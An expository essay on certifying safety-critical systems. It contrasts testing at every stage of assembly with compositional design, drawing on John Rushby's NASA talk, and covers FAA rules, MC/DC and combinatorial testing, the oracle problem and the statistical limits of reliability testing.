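# Testing at every stage versus compositional design in the certification of critical systems, with NASA as the example

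## Two ways to certify a critical system

A critical system is one whose failure could kill people or destroy something hard to replace. Examples include airliners, crewed spacecraft and the protection systems of nuclear reactors. Before such a system enters service, its makers have to persuade somebody, usually a government body, that the risk is acceptable. One broad strategy is to test the parts, then the subassemblies, then the finished whole, and fix whatever goes wrong. The other is to design the system so that its important properties can be calculated from the properties of its parts. This works only if the parts interact in no way the designers didn't intend. Real projects combine the two strategies, but they differ a good deal in which one they rely on more. The computer scientist John Rushby argued in *Beyond Integration*, a 2007 talk for NASA, that engineers who neglect the second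 strategy end up having to do an enormous amount of testing.

### Assurance, certification and levels of assembly

Assurance is a technical judgment, supported by evidence and argument, that a system or component has a stated property. Certification is official acceptance of that assurance for a given use in a given environment. The scope of certification varies by field. In computer security, certifying that a product has certain properties is separate from judging whether it suits a particular purpose, while civil aviation combines the two decisions.

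Verification means showing that something meets its stated requirements, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation means showing that the requirements, and the system built to them, serve the intended use. The difference matters when a system meets its specification but the specification is wrong. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, illustrates a closely related distinction with fuel management on an airliner. The software requirements state how to pump fuel among the tanks, and engineers verify the code against them. But the aircraft needs a safe distribution of weight and a steady supply of fuel to the engines, and code can satisfy the written requirements without delivering either. Rushby reports that essentially all flight software failures come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors, though this is based on incident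 reports and anecdote because the companies do not publish their internal data.

A level of assembly is a stage at which people put hardware or software together and test it. For software, the lowest level is a single unit of code. Above it are the integrated program, the program running on its target computer, the subsystem that computer serves, and the complete vehicle. Different fields define the levels differently. For integrated modular avionics, in which many aircraft functions share the same computers, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) distinguishes the module, the application, the system and the installation in an aircraft. Engineers generally analyse hazards from the top level down. They ask what could bring down the aircraft, then which system could cause it, and continue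 until they reach components whose internal workings they no longer analyse for safety. They write requirements for those components and demand a correct implementation. They then test from the bottom level up.

An applicant can present evidence in either of two forms. Under certification by prescribed process, a standard lists what the applicant must do and document. DO-178B, the 1992 guidelines for airborne software, has 66 objectives for the most critical software and 28 for the least critical software that it still regulates. It largely leaves unexplained why meeting them should make an aircraft safe, and Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, an earlier talk, caricatured the attitude as "we'll show how hard we've tried". Under certification by explicit argument, the applicant writes an assurance case, which sets out claims about the system, the evidence for them and the reasoning that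 connects the two, and independent assessors judge it. An assurance case can fit an unusual system far better than a general standard can, but it lacks the accumulated experience that goes into a standard. A bad one can also pass. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, found its safety case worthless. Rushby prefers explicit arguments but grants that the prescribed process has served airliners well. The FAA still works mainly by process, although its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls the DO-178 series an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. Either form can include test results or calculations, so this choice is separate from the choice between testing at every stage and compositional design.

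### Why the FAA certifies whole aircraft

US aviation rules reserve the word "product" for an aircraft, aircraft engine or propeller. Anything smaller, whether a part, material or appliance, is an "article", according to the eCFR's *§ 21.1 Applicability and definitions*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 21.1 Applicability and definitions* (2011) gives nearly the same definition of a product, in a version that dates from 1964 and was in force when Rushby spoke.

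Rushby's shorthand that the FAA certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers is right in substance, but the FAA also authorizes companies to manufacture individual articles. The maker of an autopilot, for example, can obtain an authorization under a Technical Standard Order (TSO), a minimum performance standard for one type of article. The FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* explains that this authorization permits the company to manufacture the article but does not permit anyone to install it. Installation requires a separate FAA approval, which depends on showing that the article meets the airworthiness requirements of a particular aircraft model.

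The rule exists because safety is a property of the whole aircraft. Rushby observes in *Composition of Critical Properties* that no component makes an airplane safe, though a single component can easily make it unsafe. Many dangerous situations come from unanticipated interactions, often after a fault, among systems that were supposed to be separate. In one incident, false signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched caused the slats on the wings' leading edges to retract during takeoff. An inspector who had examined the reverser and the slats separately might have found nothing wrong with either. In the complete aircraft, at least, every potential interaction is present and can be examined.

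Rushby (2007) argues in *Just-in-Time Certification* that even if safety is a property of the system, the case for it could still consist mostly of separately certified components plus an argument about how they fit together. In his view, the real obstacles are that engineers do not currently design systems so that safety can be worked out from the parts, and that existing methods for reasoning about parts do not cover everything a certifier has to consider. Both obstacles come from current practice, which can change.

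### How bought-in components strain the rule

Whole-system certification works best when the company that assembles the aircraft understands everything inside it. For a long time, this was roughly the case. Major functions such as the autopilot had their own computers, which limited how far a fault could spread, and companies like Boeing and Airbus worked closely with a small number of experienced suppliers. Rushby (2002) notes in *Modular Certification* that even then engineers informally reused arguments about components from one aircraft to the next, and that the separate computers made this easier.

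Subcontracting and commercial off-the-shelf components weaken that arrangement. The integrator, the company that joins the subsystems together, now buys designs that it may see only in part, and an outside certifier is likely to see even less. By 2011 Rushby was also worried that software was being outsourced to firms without a tradition of safety work, where the people who check compliance for the FAA are outside consultants who know less about the particular system.

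One incident in the NASA talk illustrates the kind of failure that certification can miss. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 was nearing the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London when two of its engines shut down. The crew discovered that they were critically low on fuel and landed at Amsterdam. The aircraft had two fuel control computers, which compared their condition so that the healthier one could send commands to the rest of the aircraft. Both had faults, and the one the system selected as healthier could no longer send anything. The backups stayed idle because the computers had not reported that both had failed.

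This and similar incidents lead Rushby to suspect that the prescribed process works only where there is a strong safety culture, and that outsourcing erodes that culture. The A340 case shows that a serious design flaw can survive certification. It is weaker evidence about outsourcing, because the talk does not compare systems bought from suppliers with systems that a manufacturer developed itself.

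Suppliers had a commercial complaint of their own. Honeywell's certification manager, Marty Gasiorowski, told Aviation Today in *Reusable Software Components* (2005) that an operating system for aircraft computers could not get a TSO authorization because TSOs apply to avionics functions and hardware. A supplier therefore had to resubmit its evidence, or justify reusing it, for each new system.

The FAA has loosened the rule in two places. Its *Reusable Software Components* (2004) lets a developer package the evidence for a piece of software so that later projects can take credit for it, but this credit is quite limited. The FAA writes its acceptance letter only after it has approved a product or piece of equipment that uses the component, and acceptance on one project does not guarantee acceptance on the next. The integrator must still repeat or complete much of the checking on the target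 computer, including timing analysis, memory analysis and hardware-software integration tests. The guidance on integrated modular avionics goes a little further with "incremental acceptance", in which a module or application earns credit toward an aircraft's certification before the aircraft is complete.

Rushby called such mechanisms weak in *Compositional Certification*. The first certification still covered the whole system, and the authorities reserved the right to look inside any component. The FAA's *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware* still lists both circulars.

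### The two strategies in outline

Engineers test at every stage because a component that passes its tests alone may behave differently when connected to others. They test it again once they have connected it, and then test the resulting assembly as part of a larger one. They do not need a complete theory of how the parts affect one another, because the tests can reveal interactions that nobody expected. However, the tests will miss a fault that occurs only when two parts interfere under a combination of conditions that no test includes.

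Under the compositional strategy, suppliers deliver each component with assurance about it, and the integrator calculates the assurance of the system from its design and the assurance of its components. In the pure form, which Rushby describes as a vision, the certifier never looks inside a component. The calculation depends on two properties, composability and compositionality. A component is composable if it keeps its properties in a larger system. A system is compositional if engineers can derive its properties from those of its components. For example, a navigation program may deliver a position twenty times a second on its own computer. If it still does so on a computer it shares with ten other programs, it is composable in that respect. Compositionality also lets engineers work out how closely the aircraft will hold its course from the stated behaviour of the navigation program, the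 autopilot and the control surfaces.

Dividing a system into components does not by itself guarantee either property. The designers have to specify what each component will do and what conditions it requires of its surroundings, and they have to block the routes by which one component could disturb another without using a declared interface. Tests still provide some of the assurance for each component, and somebody has to check that the models in the calculation match the hardware. But the inference from the components to the whole system now rests mainly on the design.

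### Rushby's claim

Rushby took a doctorate in computing science at Newcastle upon Tyne, joined the research institute SRI International in California in 1983 and led its Computer Science Laboratory from 1986 to 1990. The laboratory specialises in formal methods, which means building mathematical models of a system and analysing them by computer. On a personal web page, *John Rushby*, Rushby calls the verification tool PVS the group's most successful product when the page was written. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *John Rushby*, Rushby received the 2011 Harlan D. Mills Award for work on software and hardware reliability and was a member of a National Research Council study on dependable software. This background is directly relevant to certifying critical systems, and it also gives Rushby a professional interest in the compositional strategy, which would make heavy use of tools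 like PVS.

The slides of *Beyond Integration* give no date or audience. The evidence for both is the file name on SRI's website, which refers to NASA, ESMD and 2007. ESMD was NASA's Exploration Systems Mission Directorate, for which Gilbrech (2008) testified to Congress as associate administrator in *Prepared Statement By Richard Gilbrech*. The subject fits that audience. NASA's exploration organisation was responsible for Project Constellation, a programme to send people to the Moon and later to Mars. According to the National Academies, NASA had asked the National Research Council to compare seven approaches to integrating Constellation's systems. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, also from 2007, Rushby cites Constellation as a project for which certifying one fixed and finished system would not be viable, since NASA planned to develop it in steps for Earth orbit, the Moon and Mars.

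Although the talk addresses NASA, no slide cites a NASA test requirement or describes a NASA test campaign. Its examples are mostly airliners and cars, with a mention of the European rocket Ariane 5. Readers need NASA's own standards to learn how it tests.

On a single slide, Rushby writes that compositional assurance is impossible without a deliberate and successful attempt to control how subsystems interact, and that the same control helps with both clean integration and safety. Without it, engineers are left with "massive testing at every stage" and still have "no guarantee of success". The claim about compositional assurance could be true without the claim about testing, and vice versa.

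One claim is that a project that does not control interactions by design must test massively at every level of assembly. This is plausible, because if any part may affect any other, a result from one level cannot simply carry over to the next. Airliners are an imperfect check on the claim. Their makers do not practise compositional certification, and in the 2011 paper Rushby says that aircraft software undergoes "massive amounts of system and all-up testing" for which developers take no credit under DO-178B. That fits the claim, but these makers also control interactions to some extent, through separate computers and conservative design, so their testing cannot show how much a project with no such control would need.

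The other claim is that even massive testing guarantees nothing. Strictly speaking, this is true of nearly all engineering evidence, so the claim is informative only when it specifies a failure rate. US guidance for airliners uses a figure of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for each potentially catastrophic failure condition, whereas Rushby puts the limit of what can be directly measured for software at around one in a thousand. Systems without a guarantee can still have a very good record. In 2011 Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error, though this was before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight control software played a part.

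The talk gives no figures for either claim. Records of effort and cost are relevant to the first, and statistics and failure histories to the second. On the closing slide, Rushby concedes that compositional assurance "may not be fully achievable" but still recommends the techniques that support it, because they would simplify integration and probably save time and money. The second claim is therefore best read as a comparison of how much doubt each strategy leaves and how much time and money it takes.

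## What a passed test shows

A test runs a system once under particular conditions and compares what happens with what ought to happen. The conditions include the inputs, whatever the system has stored from earlier inputs, and its surroundings, such as the load on the processor, the order in which messages arrive and which other parts have already failed. Engineers use a test oracle to decide whether the result is right. A passed test shows only that the oracle detected nothing wrong in that run. Any broader conclusion about the system is an inference from a sample, and it can be wrong. For example, the design flaw in the A340's fuel computers mattered only when both computers had faults, so a test with two healthy computers would have passed.

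### Testing every case

Testing every case is one way to avoid the inference. This is practical for a program that takes a single 32-bit number (one stored as 32 binary digits) and keeps no data between runs. Mikaitis, Giordano and Rizyal (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia*, tested 24 functions in the programming language Julia on every 32-bit number for which the function gives a usable result, up to about 4.28 billion inputs per function. Only the square root and the cube root always gave the closest answer that 32 bits can represent.

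A second 32-bit input makes exhaustive testing impractical. There are then 2⁶⁴ cases, about 18 billion billion, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years. If the answer also depends on a 32-bit number stored from an earlier run, there are 2⁹⁶ cases and the time rises to about 2.5 trillion years. These counts don't include differences in timing, such as whether two messages arrive a millisecond or a microsecond apart, and there is no natural limit to the number of intervals to test.

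### Structural coverage and MC/DC

Since testers cannot run every case, they need a way to judge when they have run enough. One common measure is structural coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests exercise. Under DO-178B, engineers write tests from the requirements, then check how much of the code those tests exercise. A gap can mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the program contains code it should not have. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) sets out the main coverage measures from weakest to strongest.

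Suppose a space capsule should release its parachute if the parachute is armed (A) and either the crew has commanded release (B) or the capsule is below a set altitude (C). The program contains the decision "A and (B or C)", which has three conditions and eight possible combinations. The last column of the table gives the result if the programmer misplaces the brackets.

| Case | Armed (A) | Crew command (B) | Low altitude (C) | Required: A and (B or C) | Misplaced brackets: (A and B) or C |
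|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | release | release |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | release | release |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | release | release |
| 4 | yes | no | no | hold | hold |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | hold | release |
| 6 | no | yes | no | hold | hold |
| 7 | no | no | yes | hold | release |
| 8 | no | no | no | hold | hold |

Statement coverage means that every statement has run at least once. If the program does nothing except release the parachute when the decision is true, case 1 is enough. Decision coverage means that the decision has come out both true and false. Cases 1 and 5 achieve this, but a program that released the parachute whenever it was armed, regardless of the crew and the altimeter, would pass both tests. Condition/decision coverage also requires each condition to take both values. Cases 1 and 8 achieve this, but a program that released the parachute only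 if all three conditions held would pass both tests, and so would one that released it if any of them held.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. DO-178B calls for MC/DC on the most critical airborne software, and NASA also requires it for safety-critical code. The simplest way to show a condition's effect is with a pair of cases that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. Cases 2 and 6 differ only in whether the parachute is armed, and only case 2 releases it. Cases 2 and 4 show the effect of the crew's command, and cases 3 and 4 show the effect of the altitude. Because cases 2 and 4 each belong to two pairs, four tests are enough.

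A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests against 1,024. With 36, it is 37 against about 69 billion, which would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce counts from a 1995 survey of five aircraft computer units whose software belonged to the most critical class. Of roughly 20,000 logical expressions, two had 36 conditions or more. About 96% had three or fewer, so testing every combination would take at most eight tests per expression. MC/DC therefore saves a great deal of testing, but only on the few complicated decisions.

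### What full coverage leaves unseen

Tests can achieve full MC/DC and still miss a simple mistake in the logic. With the misplaced brackets, an unarmed parachute opens whenever the capsule is low. Cases 2, 3, 4 and 6 still give the required result and satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code, so neither the test results nor the coverage figure reveals the mistake. If the tester had picked case 7 instead of case 6, the four tests would still have met the criterion for the required decision, and one of them would have failed.

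Coverage is also a poor guide to numerical errors. For the condition "altitude greater than 2,500", MC/DC needs one test that makes it true and one that makes it false. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that tests at 25 and 32,000 would meet this requirement, but would still pass if the programmer had typed almost any other threshold between those values. They recommend testing just below, exactly at and just above the intended value.

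Full MC/DC coverage is weaker when the code splits a decision across two statements. The tutorial shows that if one statement works out "B or C" and a second combines the answer with A, three tests can achieve MC/DC on each statement separately. For the parachute, those would be cases 2, 4 and 7. Low altitude doesn't cause a release in any of them, because the parachute is unarmed in the only case where the capsule is low.

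Other problems lie outside the code that engineers measure. If nobody wrote a requirement to keep the parachute packed while the engine fires, there is no code for it, and the missing code does not lower the coverage percentage. Coverage does not depend on when a statement runs, so tests can reach 100% without producing the timing that causes a failure. Engineers also usually measure coverage on the source code, while the computer runs instructions that a compiler generates from it. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement might cover 75% or less of the generated instructions.

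The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, maintain 100% MC/DC. They find it laborious but very good at catching and preventing bugs. They have also used a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters inputs and keeps those that trigger new behaviour. It mostly found internal checks that failed in obscure circumstances, but SQLite's documentation also reports a fair number of crashes and a few wrong answers.

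A score of 100% on MC/DC can mean quite different things, depending on where the tests came from. In the NASA talk, Rushby asked whether MC/DC is evidence of good testing or of good requirements. The question arises because engineers write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. If those tests exercise every branch, the requirements must be about as detailed as the code. Rushby's 2011 paper suggests that the criterion may serve three purposes: thorough testing, very detailed requirements and the absence of unreachable code. An engineer who wrote the tests by looking at the code would serve only the first of these, and would also be likely to take whatever the code produces as the expected result, a bias that the tutorial warns about.

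### Combinatorial testing

Combinatorial testing starts from the inputs instead of the code. It relies on the idea that most failures occur when a few inputs take particular values together. A pairwise set of tests includes every combination of values for every pair of inputs. For the parachute, cases 2, 3, 5 and 8 form such a set, because all four combinations of yes and no appear for any two conditions. Case 5 exposes the misplaced brackets, which the MC/DC tests missed. But a program that released the parachute whenever it was armed would pass all four pairwise tests and fail case 4, which is in the MC/DC set.

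Mathematicians call a table of tests like this a covering array, and its advantage grows with the number of inputs. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes an array for ten on-off inputs in which 13 tests include every combination of any three inputs. Testing all combinations of all ten would take 1,024 tests. The array needs far fewer because each test covers many combinations at once. Ten inputs contain 120 groups of three, and each group has eight possible settings, for a total of 960. Each test covers 120 of these, one per group, so any such array needs at least eight tests.

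The case for the method is empirical. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large data-management system under development at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. One condition was enough in 67% of cases, two or fewer in 93% and three or fewer in 98%. They compared these results with earlier studies of other software. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of the flaws, and no failure needed more than four conditions. No failure in the Mozilla browser or the Apache web server needed more than six. In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) estimated that testing all four-way combinations would detect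 over 95% of the errors in those two programs. NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn worked, later gave the same maximum of six in *Our Research Program*, based on thousands of failure reports.

These figures are a good reason to test every pair of input values routinely, and every four- to six-way combination in critical software whose inputs have few possible values. The number of tests can be manageable. For 20 inputs with ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every four-way combination, while testing every combination of all 20 inputs would take 10²⁰.

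Even with these figures, passing a set of tests does not prove that a system is free of faults. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know in advance how many conditions must coincide to trigger the remaining faults. The reports also contain only failures that somebody noticed. The NASA reports came from development and integration testing, where a fault that required seven conditions might never have been triggered. It is partly reassuring that failures in products already in use were no harder to trigger than those in systems under development, though only 109 of the 342 recalls in the medical study could be classified.

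The method is also weaker for software that depends on sequences of events. Kuhn and colleagues mention the Mars Pathfinder lander, where a complicated series of events blocked critical processes. In the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, pairwise tests found over 80% of the bugs that produced wrong plans or no plan, but only about half of those in the planning engine and the interfaces. The tests in a covering array also do not reflect how often each case arises in service, so a run of passes does not give a failure rate.

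### When testing proves something

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, first dated August 1969, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) made the best-known remark about the limits of testing, that programmers can use tests "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He reached this conclusion after discussing a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers in a computer at his university. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years, so anyone who treated the circuit as a black box could only test a sample of them.

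The argument behind the remark is about the time needed to test a black box exhaustively, though people often quote it as an absolute rule. At a billion tests a second, testing every case of the same multiplier would take about seven months. Julia's exhaustive tests established that its 32-bit cube root always rounds correctly, provided that the function behaves the same way every time and the reference answers are right.

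The 64-bit functions better illustrate Dijkstra's point. Mikaitis and colleagues found an input for which the 64-bit cube root has a larger error than correct rounding allows, which is enough to prove that the function is not always correctly rounded. The 64-bit square root passed all of its roughly 121 billion tests, but those covered only about one in 76 million possible inputs and by themselves prove nothing about the rest.

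Systems that remember earlier inputs are harder to verify by testing. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that no finite set of tests can show that such a black box is correct. It might behave correctly for as many steps as the longest test and fail on the next one. Finite testing is conclusive only if the tester can assume something about the possible faults, such as a limit on the number of internal states.

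*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A device reads strings of the letters a and b and should accept a string only if its second-to-last letter is a. It needs four internal states to do this. A technique called the W-method builds each test by joining a string that reaches a given state, at most one further letter, and a string that helps to tell the states apart. For this device, it gives 14 different strings, including the empty one, and none is longer than four letters. Any device with no more than four states that handles those 14 correctly will handle every string correctly, whatever its length.

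The conclusion is reliable only if the limit on states is correct. One extra on-off variable can double the number of states, and the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states. Vaandrager and Melse say that a tester who cannot see inside a system usually has no sensible basis for a low limit. They propose assuming instead that any extra state can be reached with a few inputs from a state the tester already knows how to reach. This allows for far more extra states, but it is still an assumption about the inside of the system.

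Dijkstra's *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) recommends using a program's internal structure to show that if a few tested cases work, all the others must work as well. The compositional strategy applies much the same idea to whole systems. Hillel Wayne cautions in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that even a complete proof shows only that a program conforms to its specification.

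### The oracle problem

All these methods work only if somebody can recognise a wrong result. That is easy with the parachute, because the table lists the required result for every case. It is much harder with a program that predicts where a capsule will land, since running the program may be the only practical way to get an answer. Computer scientists call this the oracle problem.

Engineers can work out expected results from the requirements, but any mistake in the requirements carries over into those results. They can also compare the program's output with that of independent software, as Mikaitis and colleagues did with a library that calculates to higher precision. SQLite's developers say they run 7.2 million queries and check the answers against four other database engines, including PostgreSQL and MySQL. Such comparisons work only for functions the programs have in common, and they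 miss any error that all the programs share. Where no expected answer is available, testers can still look for crashes and failed internal checks, but they will miss a wrong number that looks plausible.

Rushby noted in the NASA talk that, given certain prior beliefs, a longer run of tests without a failure can lower an assessor's confidence in the oracle instead of raising confidence in the system. Suppose, for example, that an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a program never fails and a 99% chance that it fails in one run out of a hundred. The assessor also thinks there is a 5% chance, independent of the program's quality, that the oracle is useless and passes everything. The program then passes 1,000 tests. With a working oracle, an unreliable program would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of doing this. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the oracle is useless rises from 5%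 to about 84%, while the probability that the program never fails rises only from 1% to about 17%. The assessor would then learn more by giving the oracle some results known to be wrong than by running another thousand tests.

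## How much testing a reliability claim needs

To estimate a system's failure rate, engineers need tests that match its operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions it meets in service. If they draw the tests at random from this profile, and the oracle catches every failure, the tests are a fair sample of future service. Engineers can then calculate the highest failure rate that is plausible given the results. Modest claims need only a few thousand tests, but demonstrating the failure rates expected of airliners would take more testing than anyone could do.

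### The bound from failure-free testing

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and what happens in one hour has no effect on the next. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To set an upper limit on λ with 95% confidence, an assessor finds the rate at which the probability of running T hours without failing is 5%. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is about 3, so the limit is about 3/T. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the limit is about one failure per 1,000 hours.

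A claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the figure for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner, needs 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. If the system fails once during the test, the total needed rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

For systems that act only when called on, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, assessors count demands instead of hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the general rule that claiming a failure probability of 10⁻ˣ per demand requires 3 × 10ˣ demands without a failure for 95% confidence, and 4.6 × 10ˣ for 99%. A claim of one failure in a thousand demands therefore requires 3,000 or 4,600 tests, which is feasible for many systems.

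The confidence level measures how hard the test would have been for an unreliable system to pass. It is not the probability that the system is reliable, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

### Butler and Finelli's test durations

A program can have a failure rate even though software does not wear out, because its inputs arrive unpredictably and so its failures do too. Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, made this point in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), in answer to the objection that a program is either correct or incorrect. They then worked out what measuring that rate would require.

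In their model, every input has the same small probability p of causing a failure. If the program receives K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt), the same exponential as before with Kp as the failure rate. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second. To keep the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight to 10⁻⁹, it can fail on no more than about one input in 360 trillion.

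Butler and Finelli then calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure of a system that just meets this requirement. Running several copies at once shortens the wait in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is ten times less strict, so it would divide these times by ten. Testing ten copies would still take more than 11,000 years, and Butler and Finelli say that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. A satisfactory test would last even longer, because a single failure leaves the failure rate very uncertain.

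### Reliability growth models

These calculations leave out what engineers learn while debugging a program. Engineers can try to use that information by building a reliability growth model. They record how often the program fails as they remove each bug, fit a curve to the improvement, and extend the curve to predict the reliability of the latest version.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had measured six programs in this way. In program A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was repaired to 0.00077 after the sixth. A straight line fits the logarithms of these figures reasonably well, and its slope implies that each repair divides the failure probability by about four. If the line continued, A1 would reach the level required for flight control after 23 repairs.

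These bugs would be hard to find by testing. The 23rd bug would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so a tester running ten inputs a second would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these figures assume that a trend seen over six bugs continues unchanged while the failure probability falls by another factor of 10¹¹.

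Records from real projects also show diminishing returns from debugging. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes the debugging of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, engineers had tested the system for 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th, for 70 times. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and fixing the rarer ones that remain improves reliability very little. In a study of large IBM systems that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each have shown up only once in 5,000 years of operation.

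Littlewood considers bad repairs a more serious problem for safety-critical software. The latest repair may have introduced a new fault, and the program's earlier history gives no information about how severe that fault is. A cautious tester can treat the repaired program as new, but this leads back to the 3/T bound, with T counting only the failure-free running time since the repair.

### Several versions of one program

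Engineers protect systems against hardware faults by installing several computers and having them vote. Multi-version programming applies the same idea to software. Separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two are wrong on the same input.

If the three versions fail independently, the system fails far less often than any one of them. Suppose each version gets one input in a million wrong. Any given pair will be wrong together with probability 10⁻¹², and there are three pairs, so the system fails on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of its inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one input per second, this is 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. That meets the threshold for ultra-high reliability, about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, yet testers could establish the one-in-a-million figure for each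 version in about five weeks. Without independence, the system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

Testers cannot check whether versions fail independently when failures are this rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. If they were independent, they would fail together only about once in 3 billion hours. A hundred years of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and anyone who took this as evidence of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. The only safe course is to measure the joint failure rate directly, which takes as long as measuring the ultra-high reliability of the whole system.

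The assumption that versions fail independently can be tested on less reliable programs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Advocates of multi-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli note that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

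Programmers who work separately still tend to make similar mistakes. Littlewood gives a subtler reason why their versions fail together, which is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, every version fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and no version ever fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. If these failures were independent, any two versions would both fail on one input in a million. Instead, they both fail on one in 10,000, even if the programmers never influenced one another.

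Multi-version programming usually improves reliability, though it is hard to know by how much in a particular case. Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that nobody can assume versions fail independently, but it cannot show how often highly reliable versions fail together, because its versions were far less reliable than flight control software has to be. The question has become topical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are now experimenting with generating many programs from one specification. If a single model writes them all, there is an obvious reason to expect them to share mistakes.

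### The role of prior belief

Littlewood and Strigini published a Bayesian version of the argument in 1993, the same year as Butler and Finelli. Littlewood summarises their best-known result as follows: a system that has run for t hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing.

If the assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, Bayes' theorem gives a system that has run for T hours without failure a probability of T/(T + t) of surviving another t hours. After a thousand hours without failure, the system therefore has about a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion.

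An assessor who starts with a higher opinion of the system will reach a more favourable conclusion, but mostly because of that opinion. In a simple version of the model, the assessor initially gives the system even odds of running for M hours without failure. After T failure-free hours of testing, the assessor should give it even odds of running for another M + T. To give it even odds of a million more failure-free hours after a thousand-hour test, the assessor must already have given it even odds of 999,000. Nearly all the confidence in ultra-high reliability therefore has to come from somewhere other than the test.

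### Systems that testers can run quickly

Butler and Finelli's long durations apply to systems that receive many inputs an hour and that testers cannot run much faster than real time. The expected test time is proportional to the number of inputs per hour of service and to the time each test takes. Suppose a test takes a tenth of a second and the required failure probability is still 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. A system that receives one input an hour would need about 32 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. With one input a day it would need 16 months, and with one a month, 16 days.

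Butler and Finelli doubt that faster testing helps much in practice. A flight control system has to handle ten inputs a second, and testers cannot lower that rate. Slower systems also tend to do more computing for each input, and checking the answers can take longer than producing them. Combining fast tests with a growth model does not make the claim practical to verify either. If program A1 received one input a minute and testers ran it a thousand times faster, it would still take them 42 years to find the last bug they needed to fix.

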